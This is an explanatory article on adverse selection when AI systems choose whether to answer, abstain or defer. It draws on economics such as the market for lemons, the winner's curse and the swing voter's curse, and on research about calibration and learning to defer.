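# Adverse selection in which AI systems choose to answer or abstain

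## What is adverse selection in answering?

Adverse selection is an economics term for what can happen when people choose whether to take part in something and know things that others do not. For instance, people who expect to need medical care tend to want health insurance most, so an insurer's customers may be sicker than the general public. Something similar can happen when AI systems are allowed to decline questions. If a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text replies) can say "I don't know", the answers it gives are not a random sample of those it could have given. When several models, or models and people together, choose in this way, their choices also determine who answers each question and which questions go unanswered.

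Research on adverse selection in answering rarely uses that name. The theory comes mostly from work on used goods and insurance, and some of the clearest evidence comes from psychology experiments on people. Machine-learning researchers have written much more about when a single model should abstain than about what happens when many models do.

### Basic terms

*Abstention* means declining to answer a question. For example, a model asked who won a regional chess title in 1953 might reply that it does not know. *Deferral* means abstaining so that a specific other party answers instead, as when a pharmacy's chatbot passes a question about doses to the pharmacist.

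*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 48 of them right has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 80%. Neither number means much alone. A model can raise its selective accuracy by answering only trivially easy questions, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question makes no mistakes but gives no answers.

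*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model marks "70% sure" are correct. A model that gets 60% of questions right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to skip. For that, confidence must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property usually called discrimination.

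*Edge* is a system's expected performance on a question minus that of the alternative, which may be another model, a person, a crowd or a market price. If a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of answering a tax question correctly, and an accountant would get it right 90% of the time, the model's edge is minus ten points. If it estimates a 40% chance on an obscure question that everyone else gets right 20% of the time, its edge is plus twenty points. Much of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing high confidence with a large edge.

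The answers left once every system has decided whether to answer form the *answer pool*.

### Reasons for not answering

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, groups the reasons for abstaining into three kinds: a fault in the question, a lack of knowledge in the model, and a conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Adverse selection in answering mainly concerns lack of knowledge, because in that case the decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may have the chemistry right. It is selecting questions by danger, so the questions it still answers need not be hard ones.

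Questions without a usable answer are a separate problem. Some are about things nobody could know. Others are unclear, and *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole et al., 2023) studies cases where the uncertainty lies in what the questioner meant. If no valid answer exists, nobody has an advantage in answering, and everyone should abstain.

Recognizing that a question has no valid answer seems to be a different skill from knowing things. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the valid answers from some questions in a reading test and counted how often models answered them anyway. Two Gemini models from Google whose accuracy differed by 0.003 differed by 0.42 in this false-answer rate. Printing a "none" option lowered the false-answer rate of all eleven models, but ten of them then abstained more often on questions that did have an answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*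 (2026) measures the two errors separately by asking each question twice, once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, and offering the choice to abstain both times. Abstaining when the right option is present counts as a false abstention, and picking any option when it is missing counts as a false commitment.

### From used cars to answers

The classic account of adverse selection is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where a lemon is a bad car. Owners know how good their cars are but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price *p* (up to 2), owners sell only if their cars are worth less than *p* to them, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that car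 at three quarters of *p* and declines. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold, even though each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof took the phrase "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks. According to one of them, it can occur wherever the customer "has freedom to buy or not to buy". A similar problem can occur when an AI system is free to answer or abstain.

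| Setting | Who holds the private information | Who chooses | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | The owner, who has driven the car | The owner, who sells or keeps it | The buyer, and owners of good cars who cannot get a fair price |
| Health insurance | The applicant, who knows their own health | The applicant, who buys or stays out | The insurer, and healthy people priced out |
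| Answering | The model, whose internal confidence others cannot see | The model, or a rule applied to its confidence | The user of the answer pool, and whoever gets the leftover questions |

Researchers can directly test whether a model holds private information of this kind and whether that information affects its choice to answer or abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

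In Akerlof's market, owners hold back their good cars because the market price is too low for them, whereas a model that abstains for lack of knowledge holds back the answers it expects to be bad. An honest model that knows its own limits should therefore improve the pool of answers, while whoever takes on the questions it declines gets a worse set. The pool of answers gets worse when the model misjudges what it knows or is rewarded for answering regardless. Scoring rules often provide that reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains that guessing is the better policy under a rule that scores a mistake no lower than an abstention.

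Markets for AI services more closely resemble the used-car market in Akerlof's model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies that model to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that hire one another based on self-descriptions. The provider knows how good its agent is but the caller does not, so every provider gains by overstating its agent's quality. Good agents are then paid only for average quality, which gives them reason to leave the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which employers likewise cannot observe how able each agent is at each task. Public test scores may not solve the problem. In the market simulated in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), some low-quality systems score well on outside tests, and their sellers willingly publish the scores.

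### Three effects that look alike

People who complain that self-selected answers are misleading may mean that the answered questions are easier than average, that the unanswered ones are harder than average, or that the people or models answering are not the best available. These problems can occur together, but they cause different kinds of harm.

If a model answers the easier questions and declines the harder ones, its accuracy on those it answers overstates how well it would do on all of them. In another part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer them all, it got 63.7% right. When it was also given the option to decline, it answered 43.4% of the same questions and got 69.1% of those right. Its correct answers fell from 637 to 300, and its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134. The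 researchers also urged the model to be cautious and warned it that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, so some of the abstentions may have been a response to the warning rather than to ignorance.

GPT-4o's confidence, measured by its output probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its choices about when to answer did. On a separate set of questions from the same source, a randomly picked right answer had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one about 90% of the time. With a ranking that good, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given a selective accuracy above 80%.

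For a single model and a fixed list of questions, if the questions it answers are easier for it than average, the ones it skips must be harder than average, but the two differences can be very unequal in size. If a model would get 80 of 100 questions right and skips five on which its chance is only 10%, its selective accuracy rises to about 84%. Few people would notice that change, but the person who receives the five skipped questions gets only very hard ones. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports such a gap for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that answered from supplied documents. It scored 53.84% on the questions it chose to answer and 10.94% on those it had declined, when made to answer them. Questions that are hard for that model with those documents might be easy for someone with better documents, which is the reason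 to defer them.

The quality of the models that answer can be judged only by comparing them with other models, not from one model's coverage or accuracy. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before starting tasks that are carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal. All of them overestimated, but by very different amounts. On one set of tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B overshot by 38 percentage points and the frontier model GLM-5.2 by 13. Suppose, with invented success rates, that the small model succeeds on 30% of tasks and the large one on 50%. With errors of that size, they would predict 68% and 63%, so anyone who gave the job to the more confident model would pick the weaker one. This is related to the winner's curse, in which whoever is selected for the highest estimate tends to have overestimated. It can happen even when answered and unanswered questions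 are equally difficult.

### When selection helps

Self-selection can also work in the other direction. In *Selection in Insurance Markets*, Einav and Finkelstein (2011) review evidence that in some markets, people who buy insurance cost insurers less than those who don't would. For example, cautious people are more likely to buy long-term care insurance and less likely to end up in a nursing home. The economist David Hemenway called this "propitious" selection in 1990, and it is now usually called *advantageous selection*. The original theory ruled this out by assuming that people differ only in their risk, but they also differ in how cautious they are.

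For answering, the best-known demonstration used people. In Bennett (2020), *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, one group chose 25 of 100 fairly easy two-option questions, five from each block of twenty, while a control group answered 25 randomly assigned questions. Choosers got 86% right and the control group 67%, partly because choosers preferred easy questions, so the crowd's majority answer over all 100 questions is a better test. It was right 82.5% of the time with choice and 73.0% without, even though nobody in the choosing group had answered seven of the questions, which Bennett scored as coin tosses. However, a repeat of the same design weakens this result, with 76.0% right with choice and 78.5% without. A version in which people could answer as many questions as they liked reached 82.0%, and its finer measures, such as the average share of correct answers per question, clearly favoured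 choice.

In those choices, people favored questions that everyone found easy. The correlation between a question's average difficulty rating and the chance that someone chose it was -0.90. That preference alone concentrates answers where they are least needed. But people also chose 38% of the questions that they rated as easier than their peers did, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This second tendency resembles choosing by edge, and it is the one that matches questions with people who know the answers.

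Self-selection works only as long as the feeling of knowing is a fair guide. Bennett warns that a self-selected crowd may do worse than an assigned one on questions where more confident people are less accurate. The capital of Australia would be such a question if people who wrongly think it is Sydney were keener to answer than those who half remember Canberra. Whether selection is adverse or advantageous therefore depends mainly on whether answerers' estimates of their edge track their real edge.

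Language models have a mixed record even on the simpler task of predicting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Their decisions were roughly rational given their overconfident estimates. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as their failures accumulated, mostly because they declined more contracts. They barely improved at telling which ones to decline.

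These contracts had a fixed price and no rival bidder. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would do well on them but could still take questions away from someone better placed to answer.

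## When should a model answer and when should it defer?

A model with nobody to defer to only needs to compare its confidence with a fixed threshold. When someone else could answer instead, the right threshold depends on how well they would do on the same question.

### The rule for a lone model

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and an abstention scores nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero when

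*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. This threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. On some benchmarks, the model is told the penalty in advance.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern recognition systems. In Chow's version, if the penalty is 1 for an error and *e* for an abstention, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below *e*. This is the same rule, with *e* equal to 1/(1 + *k*). Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from how often it abstains at each threshold. If raising the threshold from 70% to 71% makes a system abstain on another 2% of questions, it would have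 got about 30% of those additional questions wrong. The calculation requires accurate probabilities but no marked answers.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Risk is the average loss on the questions a system answers, so when answers are either right or wrong, it equals one minus selective accuracy. A graph of the lowest achievable risk at each level of coverage shows what a system gains by answering less. They were especially interested in the end of the curve where the system must never be wrong. If the learner has a finite list of candidate rules and one of them is perfect, it can safely answer wherever all the candidates that fit its training data agree. The share of questions it skips shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite list there may be no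 such guarantee. Even for classifiers that separate two groups with a straight line, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which a learner that must never be wrong has to skip every question.

A designer who doesn't know how heavily to penalize abstentions can instead cap the error rate among answers or set a minimum share of questions to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer the questions with the lowest risk of error and skip those above a cut-off. The cut-off can differ between approaches. Suppose a system has a 4% risk of error on each of 50 questions and a 14% risk on each of 50 others. Under a 10% cap on the error rate, it should answer all 100, because the average risk is 9%. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 9 and an abstention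 scores 0, it should skip the riskier 50, because answering them would lose an average of 0.4 points per question.

Real systems have to estimate these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and gets better results on remote-sensing images by using a separate threshold for each class of image. Language models' estimates can be bad enough that following the rule is worse than always abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests a separate component that checks answers from the open model Qwen3-14B and releases only those whose estimated probability of being right exceeds a threshold. On trivia questions, using the checker instead of the model's own calibrated confidence raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds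 of 65% and 85%. When the researchers applied the checker, without adjusting it, to a second set of factual questions, it scored lower than a system that always abstains would have.

### The rule when someone else can answer

Now suppose that another party has a probability *q* of being right on the same question, and that asking them has a cost. The expected score from deferring is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*), minus that cost. Comparing this with the expected score from answering gives a simple rule: the model should answer when

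*p* > *q* − *c*,

where *c* is the cost of asking divided by 1 + *k*. This converts the cost into accuracy, so a *c* of 0.05 means that asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. In terms of edge, the model should answer unless its edge is negative by at least *c*. The penalty for errors otherwise drops out, because it applies to whoever answers. It matters again if abstaining is also allowed, since nobody should answer when both *p* and *q* − *c* are below *k*/(1 + *k*).

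*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved the version of this rule in which asking carries no penalty and only accuracy counts. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) had already shown how it relates to the rule for a model working alone. If the other party's expected loss is the same on every question, *q* − *c* is constant and a fixed threshold works well. A system that defers whenever its confidence is below 75% therefore treats the person who receives its questions as equally good at all of them.

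People are rarely equally accurate on every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. The model should defer on illnesses the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly confident.

### A worked example

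Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gets equal numbers of questions about common prescriptions and rare drug interactions. In this invented example, the chatbot is right 90% of the time on common prescriptions, and the pharmacist 98%. On rare interactions, the chatbot is right 60% of the time, and the pharmacist, answering from memory, 45%. The chatbot is 90% confident in every answer about common prescriptions and 60% confident in every answer about rare interactions, so it is perfectly calibrated.

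| Rule | Common prescriptions | Rare interactions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers if more than 75% confident, otherwise defers | Chatbot, 90% | Pharmacist, 45% | 67.5% |
| Pharmacist answers everything | Pharmacist, 98% | Pharmacist, 45% | 71.5% |
| Chatbot answers everything | Chatbot, 90% | Chatbot, 60% | 75% |
| Whoever has the edge answers | Pharmacist, 98% | Chatbot, 60% | 79% |

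The 75% threshold does worse than either party alone because it gives each of them the questions on which the other is better. No threshold raises accuracy above 75%, since the chatbot answers every question when the threshold is below 60% and the pharmacist answers every question when it is 90% or above. Better calibration can't help either, because the chatbot is already perfectly calibrated. It lacks an estimate of the pharmacist's accuracy on each type of question. The pharmacist's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a threshold of 71.5% would produce the same split.

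Selective accuracy would hide the problem. The chatbot answers half the questions under either rule, but its selective accuracy is 90% with the 75% threshold and 60% when it defers by edge. Someone who looked only at the chatbot's answers would choose the threshold, even though it is the worse system.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that, when the model and the person are both calibrated, the part of the system that decides who answers needs to track whether the person's chance of being right is above or below the model's confidence. It doesn't need the person's exact accuracy. For the chatbot and the pharmacist, it would be enough to record that the pharmacist's accuracy is above 90% on common prescriptions and below 60% on rare interactions. The more finely the person's accuracy varies from question to question, the more detail the system has to track.

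The pharmacist adds only eight points of accuracy on common prescriptions, so the chatbot should answer everything itself if the burden of asking outweighs that gain.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues trained a model both to make predictions and to decide when to hand over to an expert, aiming to make the whole system accurate. They called this *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag do this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. On each training question, the model learns to give more weight to the true answer, and also to "defer" if the expert got that question right.

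With enough data and a flexible enough model, the weight on each answer approaches that answer's probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the weight on deferring approaches *q*/(1 + *q*). Picking the largest weight then gives the same decisions as the deferral rule when the cost of asking is zero. In the pharmacy example, the weights on the chatbot's best answer and on deferring would be 0.45 and 0.49 for common prescriptions, and 0.41 and 0.31 for rare interactions.

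The training data must include the question, the true answer and the expert's answer. The expert's answer is needed only to show whether the expert was right, but collecting it for a large dataset is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer expert answers, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They had human labels for only 5,000 training images, so they used these to train a model to predict when a person would be wrong, and used its predictions for 50,000 more. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated person alone. A system that estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately, then picked whichever was higher, was right 95.1% of the time, no better than the person alone.

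Separate estimates can fall short because a model trained without considering the expert uses some of its limited capacity on cases the expert could handle. This matters most when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on half the categories, training the two parts together gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when they were trained separately. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), however, Mozannar and others later showed that the 2020 joint-training method can miss a perfect division of labour even when the model can represent one.

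Joint training is also impractical for anyone who uses a language model through a paid service and cannot retrain it. They have to estimate *p* and *q* separately and compare them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives some support for this approach. It estimates the probability of each answer separately from each expert's chance of being right, and proves a limit on how much errors in those estimates can worsen the resulting decisions.

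It may also be unclear whose answers to collect. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. That would work for a hospital whose doctors have similar strengths, but not for a doctor who is unusually good at cases colleagues find hard. Experts may also have information that the model never sees, such as the results of a physical examination. The model then has to learn, without seeing this information, which cases it helps with.

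Combining a classifier with an expert can also produce a larger gap between groups than either produces alone. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier flagged offensive tweets and could defer to a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The gap between the two groups in the rate of wrongly flagged tweets was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert. When the system used whichever of the two was more confident, the gap was 0.449.

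### Predicting other models' accuracy

Most of the evidence suggests that a language model is no better than another model at predicting whether it will answer a question correctly. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Llama gets 78.3% of such questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

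Past results predicted whether an answer was right better than a model's own confidence did. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on records of which answers from eight models had been right. It then judged answers to general-knowledge exam questions more accurately than Llama3-70B, a much larger model, judged its own. With errors limited to 5%, its judgements allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama's confidence did. However, Qwen3-8B read each answer before judging it, so a system that has to decide whether to defer before generating an answer would not have that advantage.

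Models can predict one another partly because they find the same things hard. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, showed twelve models the questions from a capability test and asked each to predict its own success rate in different subjects. A model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with its actual success rates. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.62, and the average of their actual results correlated at 0.83. Only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a particular model.

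This shared difficulty is useful for predicting accuracy but much less so for deciding when to defer. If a question is hard for both models, *p* and *q* are both low, and the difference between them may be zero. A deferral rule needs to identify the questions that only one model would get right, because accuracy on the others is the same whichever model answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would be right, using either its own internal activity or that of another model reading the same question. They compared three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Across all the questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. Where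 only one of the two models was right, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. It therefore seems to contain some information about the model's factual accuracy that another model's activity lacks, perhaps because each model remembers different facts. But predictions on factual questions were much less accurate where the models differed, which is where they would be most useful for deferral.

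A model may also judge another model's general ability, rather than its chance of answering a single question correctly. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), models compared pairs of transcripts from tests that had become too easy to separate the best systems by score. These comparisons helped to predict the abilities of newer models, including some stronger than any the judges had been given for reference. But judges that predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, underestimated them. An older model deciding when to defer to a newer one might similarly answer too many questions itself.

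Training a model to judge reasoning, including other models' reasoning, may help it decide when to abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to pick the more trustworthy of two attempts at a mathematics problem. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.6 points higher than with standard training on a measure that combines how accurately it abstained with how often it abstained when it should have.

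### Predicting people's accuracy

Language models are worse at estimating how well people will do. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had answered. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the real difficulty was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. It was 0.41 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, but 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44.

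The models' difficulty ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, and the advanced models tended to rate questions as too easy. One cause may be that the models had so little trouble answering the questions. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) also finds that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty on a reading and writing test. A model with this bias would overestimate *q* and defer too many questions, especially the ones that people find hardest.

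Li and colleagues also report that the models' difficulty ratings barely predicted which questions the models got wrong. A model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, though, because the models were rating difficulty for students and were given the correct answers.

Other methods work better than asking a model directly how hard a question is. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models simulate classrooms of students taking a mathematics test, and estimated each question's difficulty from the results. The correlation with real American students' results reached 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth. Models that were weaker at mathematics made better predictions. On the reading and writing test, a small language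 model trained on real difficulty levels also did better than GPT-4.1, the best of the large models that the researchers asked directly. For deferral, the model that is best at answering questions may therefore not be the best at estimating what people can answer.

### Acting on the estimates

A model can make the wrong choice even when it has information about the other party. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models learned how accurate they and a teammate had been so far, then chose whether to answer a question or delegate it. One model wrote that it and its teammate both had 36% accuracy and that it had no confident knowledge of the video game in question, but it answered anyway. Another kept a question because its average was 64% and its teammate's was 36%. Comparing averages like this repeats the mistake of using the pharmacist's overall accuracy as a threshold.

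Newer models can be very good at deciding when to defer if they have enough information to calculate the best choice. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests whether models delegate jobs to imperfect partners when they should. In one scenario, a partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding, which makes delegating slightly better than using a backup. The model then sees the partner fail at an unrelated job, which should not change its decision. Across all scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice at 962 of 972 decision points, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at 787. Outside such tests, a model would usually have to estimate the partner's chance of success itself.

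## Why can a believed edge mislead?

A model can follow the deferral rule exactly and still answer questions it should have deferred, because its estimate of its edge can be wrong. Even if these estimates are right on average, they tend to be too high in the cases where they lead the model to answer. In a group, even a model that knows its own accuracy can make the group's answer worse by contributing. Economists have analyzed both problems in investments, auctions and elections.

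### The winner's curse

Suppose five models each estimate their own accuracy on some type of question, and the one with the highest estimate answers. The models' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each estimate equals the model's true accuracy plus a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the models are not overconfident on average.

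The estimates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages about 83%. But real differences between models account for only 25/125, or a fifth, of the variance in the estimates. The winner's true accuracy is therefore, on average, only a fifth as far above 70% as its estimate, or about 73%.

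This is the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With normal distributions, the average overstatement is

(1 − *w*) × *s* × *m*,

where *w* is the share of the variance that reflects real differences, *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates and *m* is the expected maximum in standard deviations. For the five models, this is 0.8 × 11.2 × 1.16, or about 10 points. With twenty models, the winner would expect 91% and deliver 74%, so extra competitors raise the claim much faster than the result.

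Choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random, which would give 70% accuracy. The harm comes when someone compares the winning estimate with an outside alternative. They would give these questions to a model with an estimated accuracy of 83% but an actual accuracy of 73%, instead of to a person who is right 78% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what is known about options of that kind. In the example, this means shrinking each estimate towards the average:

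corrected estimate = 70% + 0.2 × (estimate − 70%).

Shrinkage reduces an estimate of 83% to 72.6%. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them changes the expected result but not which model ranks first. The ranking can change when some models estimate their own accuracy more precisely than others. For example, if one model's estimate is 80% with an error of 5 points, it shrinks halfway toward 70%, to 75%. A rival's estimate of 90% with an error of 15 points shrinks to 72%, so the model with the lower original estimate should answer.

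The optimizer's curse weakens as the real differences between options grow, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice between three options and measured disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error. Disappointment was 0.85 when the options were equally good. When each option was one standard deviation better than the next, they originally reported 0.22, then corrected this to 0.54 in 2007.

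Shrinkage also requires an average based on real results. If all five models' accuracy were overstated by a further 10 points, the winner's claimed accuracy would be 93%, but its actual accuracy would still be 73%. Shrinking towards the average claimed accuracy of 80% would not remove any of the added 10 points of error.

A model that answers only when it estimates that it has an edge can suffer a version of the winner's curse even without rivals. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyze the equivalent case of a system that accepts a change to itself only if the change appears to help. Their calculation can be applied to a model that defers to a person unless it estimates that it would do better. If the model is actually 5 points worse than the person and estimates the difference with an error of 5 points, it will estimate that it has an edge about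 16% of the time. In those cases, it will overestimate its edge by an average of 7.6 points.

Hu and Tang also measured the curse in practice by having Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. When they scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The same inflation can occur when someone picks a router by its test score.

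### When winning is bad news

So far, we have assumed that one model's estimate gives no information about another model's accuracy. But in many auctions, the bidders all estimate the same thing. If several companies bid for the right to drill for oil, the winner learns that every other company thought there was less oil than it did. A sensible bidder allows for this in advance and bids less.

Something similar happens when a question is about equally hard for every model. Suppose that all five models have the same true accuracy on a question, again drawn from a distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each estimates it with an independent error of 10 points. The highest estimate is about 82% on average, but the model that made it is only 70% accurate on average, because its estimate was the highest by chance. If that model shrinks its estimate as before,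 it gets 72%, which is still too high. It would have to take account of the other models' lower estimates to remove the remaining error.

When only one model answers a question, the others' abstentions may be a sign that it has overestimated its edge. Blandfort and Pawar found that the same subjects tend to be hard for different language models, so a question the others abstained on may be hard for this one too. Traders face the same problem when someone better informed is willing to take the other side of a bet.

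### The swing voter's curse

Many systems ask several models a question and take the majority answer. A model that abstains leaves the decision to the models that vote. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) shows that even a voter who is right more often than not should sometimes abstain.

In one example, voters choose between keeping a policy and replacing it. Everyone wants to replace it if the cost of doing so is low and keep it if the cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost. The rest know only that it has a 90% chance of being high. If all the uninformed voters vote to keep the policy, one of their votes can change the result only if someone else has voted to replace it. Only an informed voter would do that, and only if the cost is low. An uninformed vote to keep the policy therefore matters only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed voters switched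 sides, they would risk outvoting the informed voters in the much more likely case that the cost is high. They do best by abstaining, even though they are 90% sure which option is better.

The reasoning depends on considering only the cases where a vote changes the result. Suppose that an expert is right 95% of the time on two-option questions, another voter is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the second vote changes nothing. If they disagree, the votes tie and a coin toss replaces the expert's answer. They disagree on 41% of questions, and the expert is right on 93% of those.

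| Who votes | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Expert (95%) alone | 95% |
| Expert and one 60% voter, with ties settled by a coin toss | 77.5% |
| Expert and two 60% voters | 81.6% |
| One 80% voter | 80% |
| Three 80% voters | 89.6% |

The two weaker voters reduce accuracy from 95% to 81.6%, because they outvote the expert whenever both are wrong. If only one of them abstains, however, accuracy falls further, to 77.5%. Each should therefore vote if the other votes and abstain if the other abstains. Models that decide separately could get stuck with both weaker models voting, whereas a designer who controls all the models can remove those two votes.

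The three 80% voters are the opposite case. Any one of them could defer to another, but together they are right nearly 90% of the time, because two of them must be wrong at once to produce a wrong answer. Adding two 80% voters to a third improves on the third voter's answer as long as that voter is right less than about 94% of the time. Adding two 60% voters helps only if the third is right less than about 69% of the time. Whether a model should vote therefore depends on the other voters' accuracy as well as its own.

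### How many should vote?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer divide voters into those who know the truth and those who know only the shared odds. McMurray (2009), in *Information and Voting*, allows for any level of knowledge in between. If accuracy is spread evenly from 50% to 100% in a very large electorate, the 59% of voters who are right at least 71% of the time should vote. The rest have useful information, but counting their votes equally would do more harm than good.

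A large minority abstains even when nobody knows much. If the best-informed voters are right only 51% of the time, the best-informed 56% should vote. More should vote when voters are more alike. If their accuracy ranges from 63% to 88%, about 95% should vote. McMurray also describes an electorate in which 2% are right 99% of the time and everyone else is right 51% of the time. Everyone in it votes, because many slightly informative votes are valuable together.

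Ideally, each vote would have a weight that reflects its accuracy. Abstention is a crude substitute that gives some votes a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one. If errors are independent and votes are properly weighted, it takes eight agreeing voters with 60% accuracy to outweigh one expert with 95% accuracy. An AI system with reliable records of each model's accuracy could use such weights and wouldn't need the weaker models to abstain.

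### A laboratory test

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005) tested the theory on 56 Princeton students over 240 elections. In each election, seven students could vote on which of two jars the experimenters had picked, or abstain. Each student saw one ball from the jar, with a 25% chance that its colour revealed which jar it was. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong, whether or not they had voted.

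Students who saw a revealing colour always voted for the correct jar. When the jars were equally likely, those who learned nothing abstained 91% of the time. This fits the theory, but people with no opinion might abstain without thinking about the other voters.

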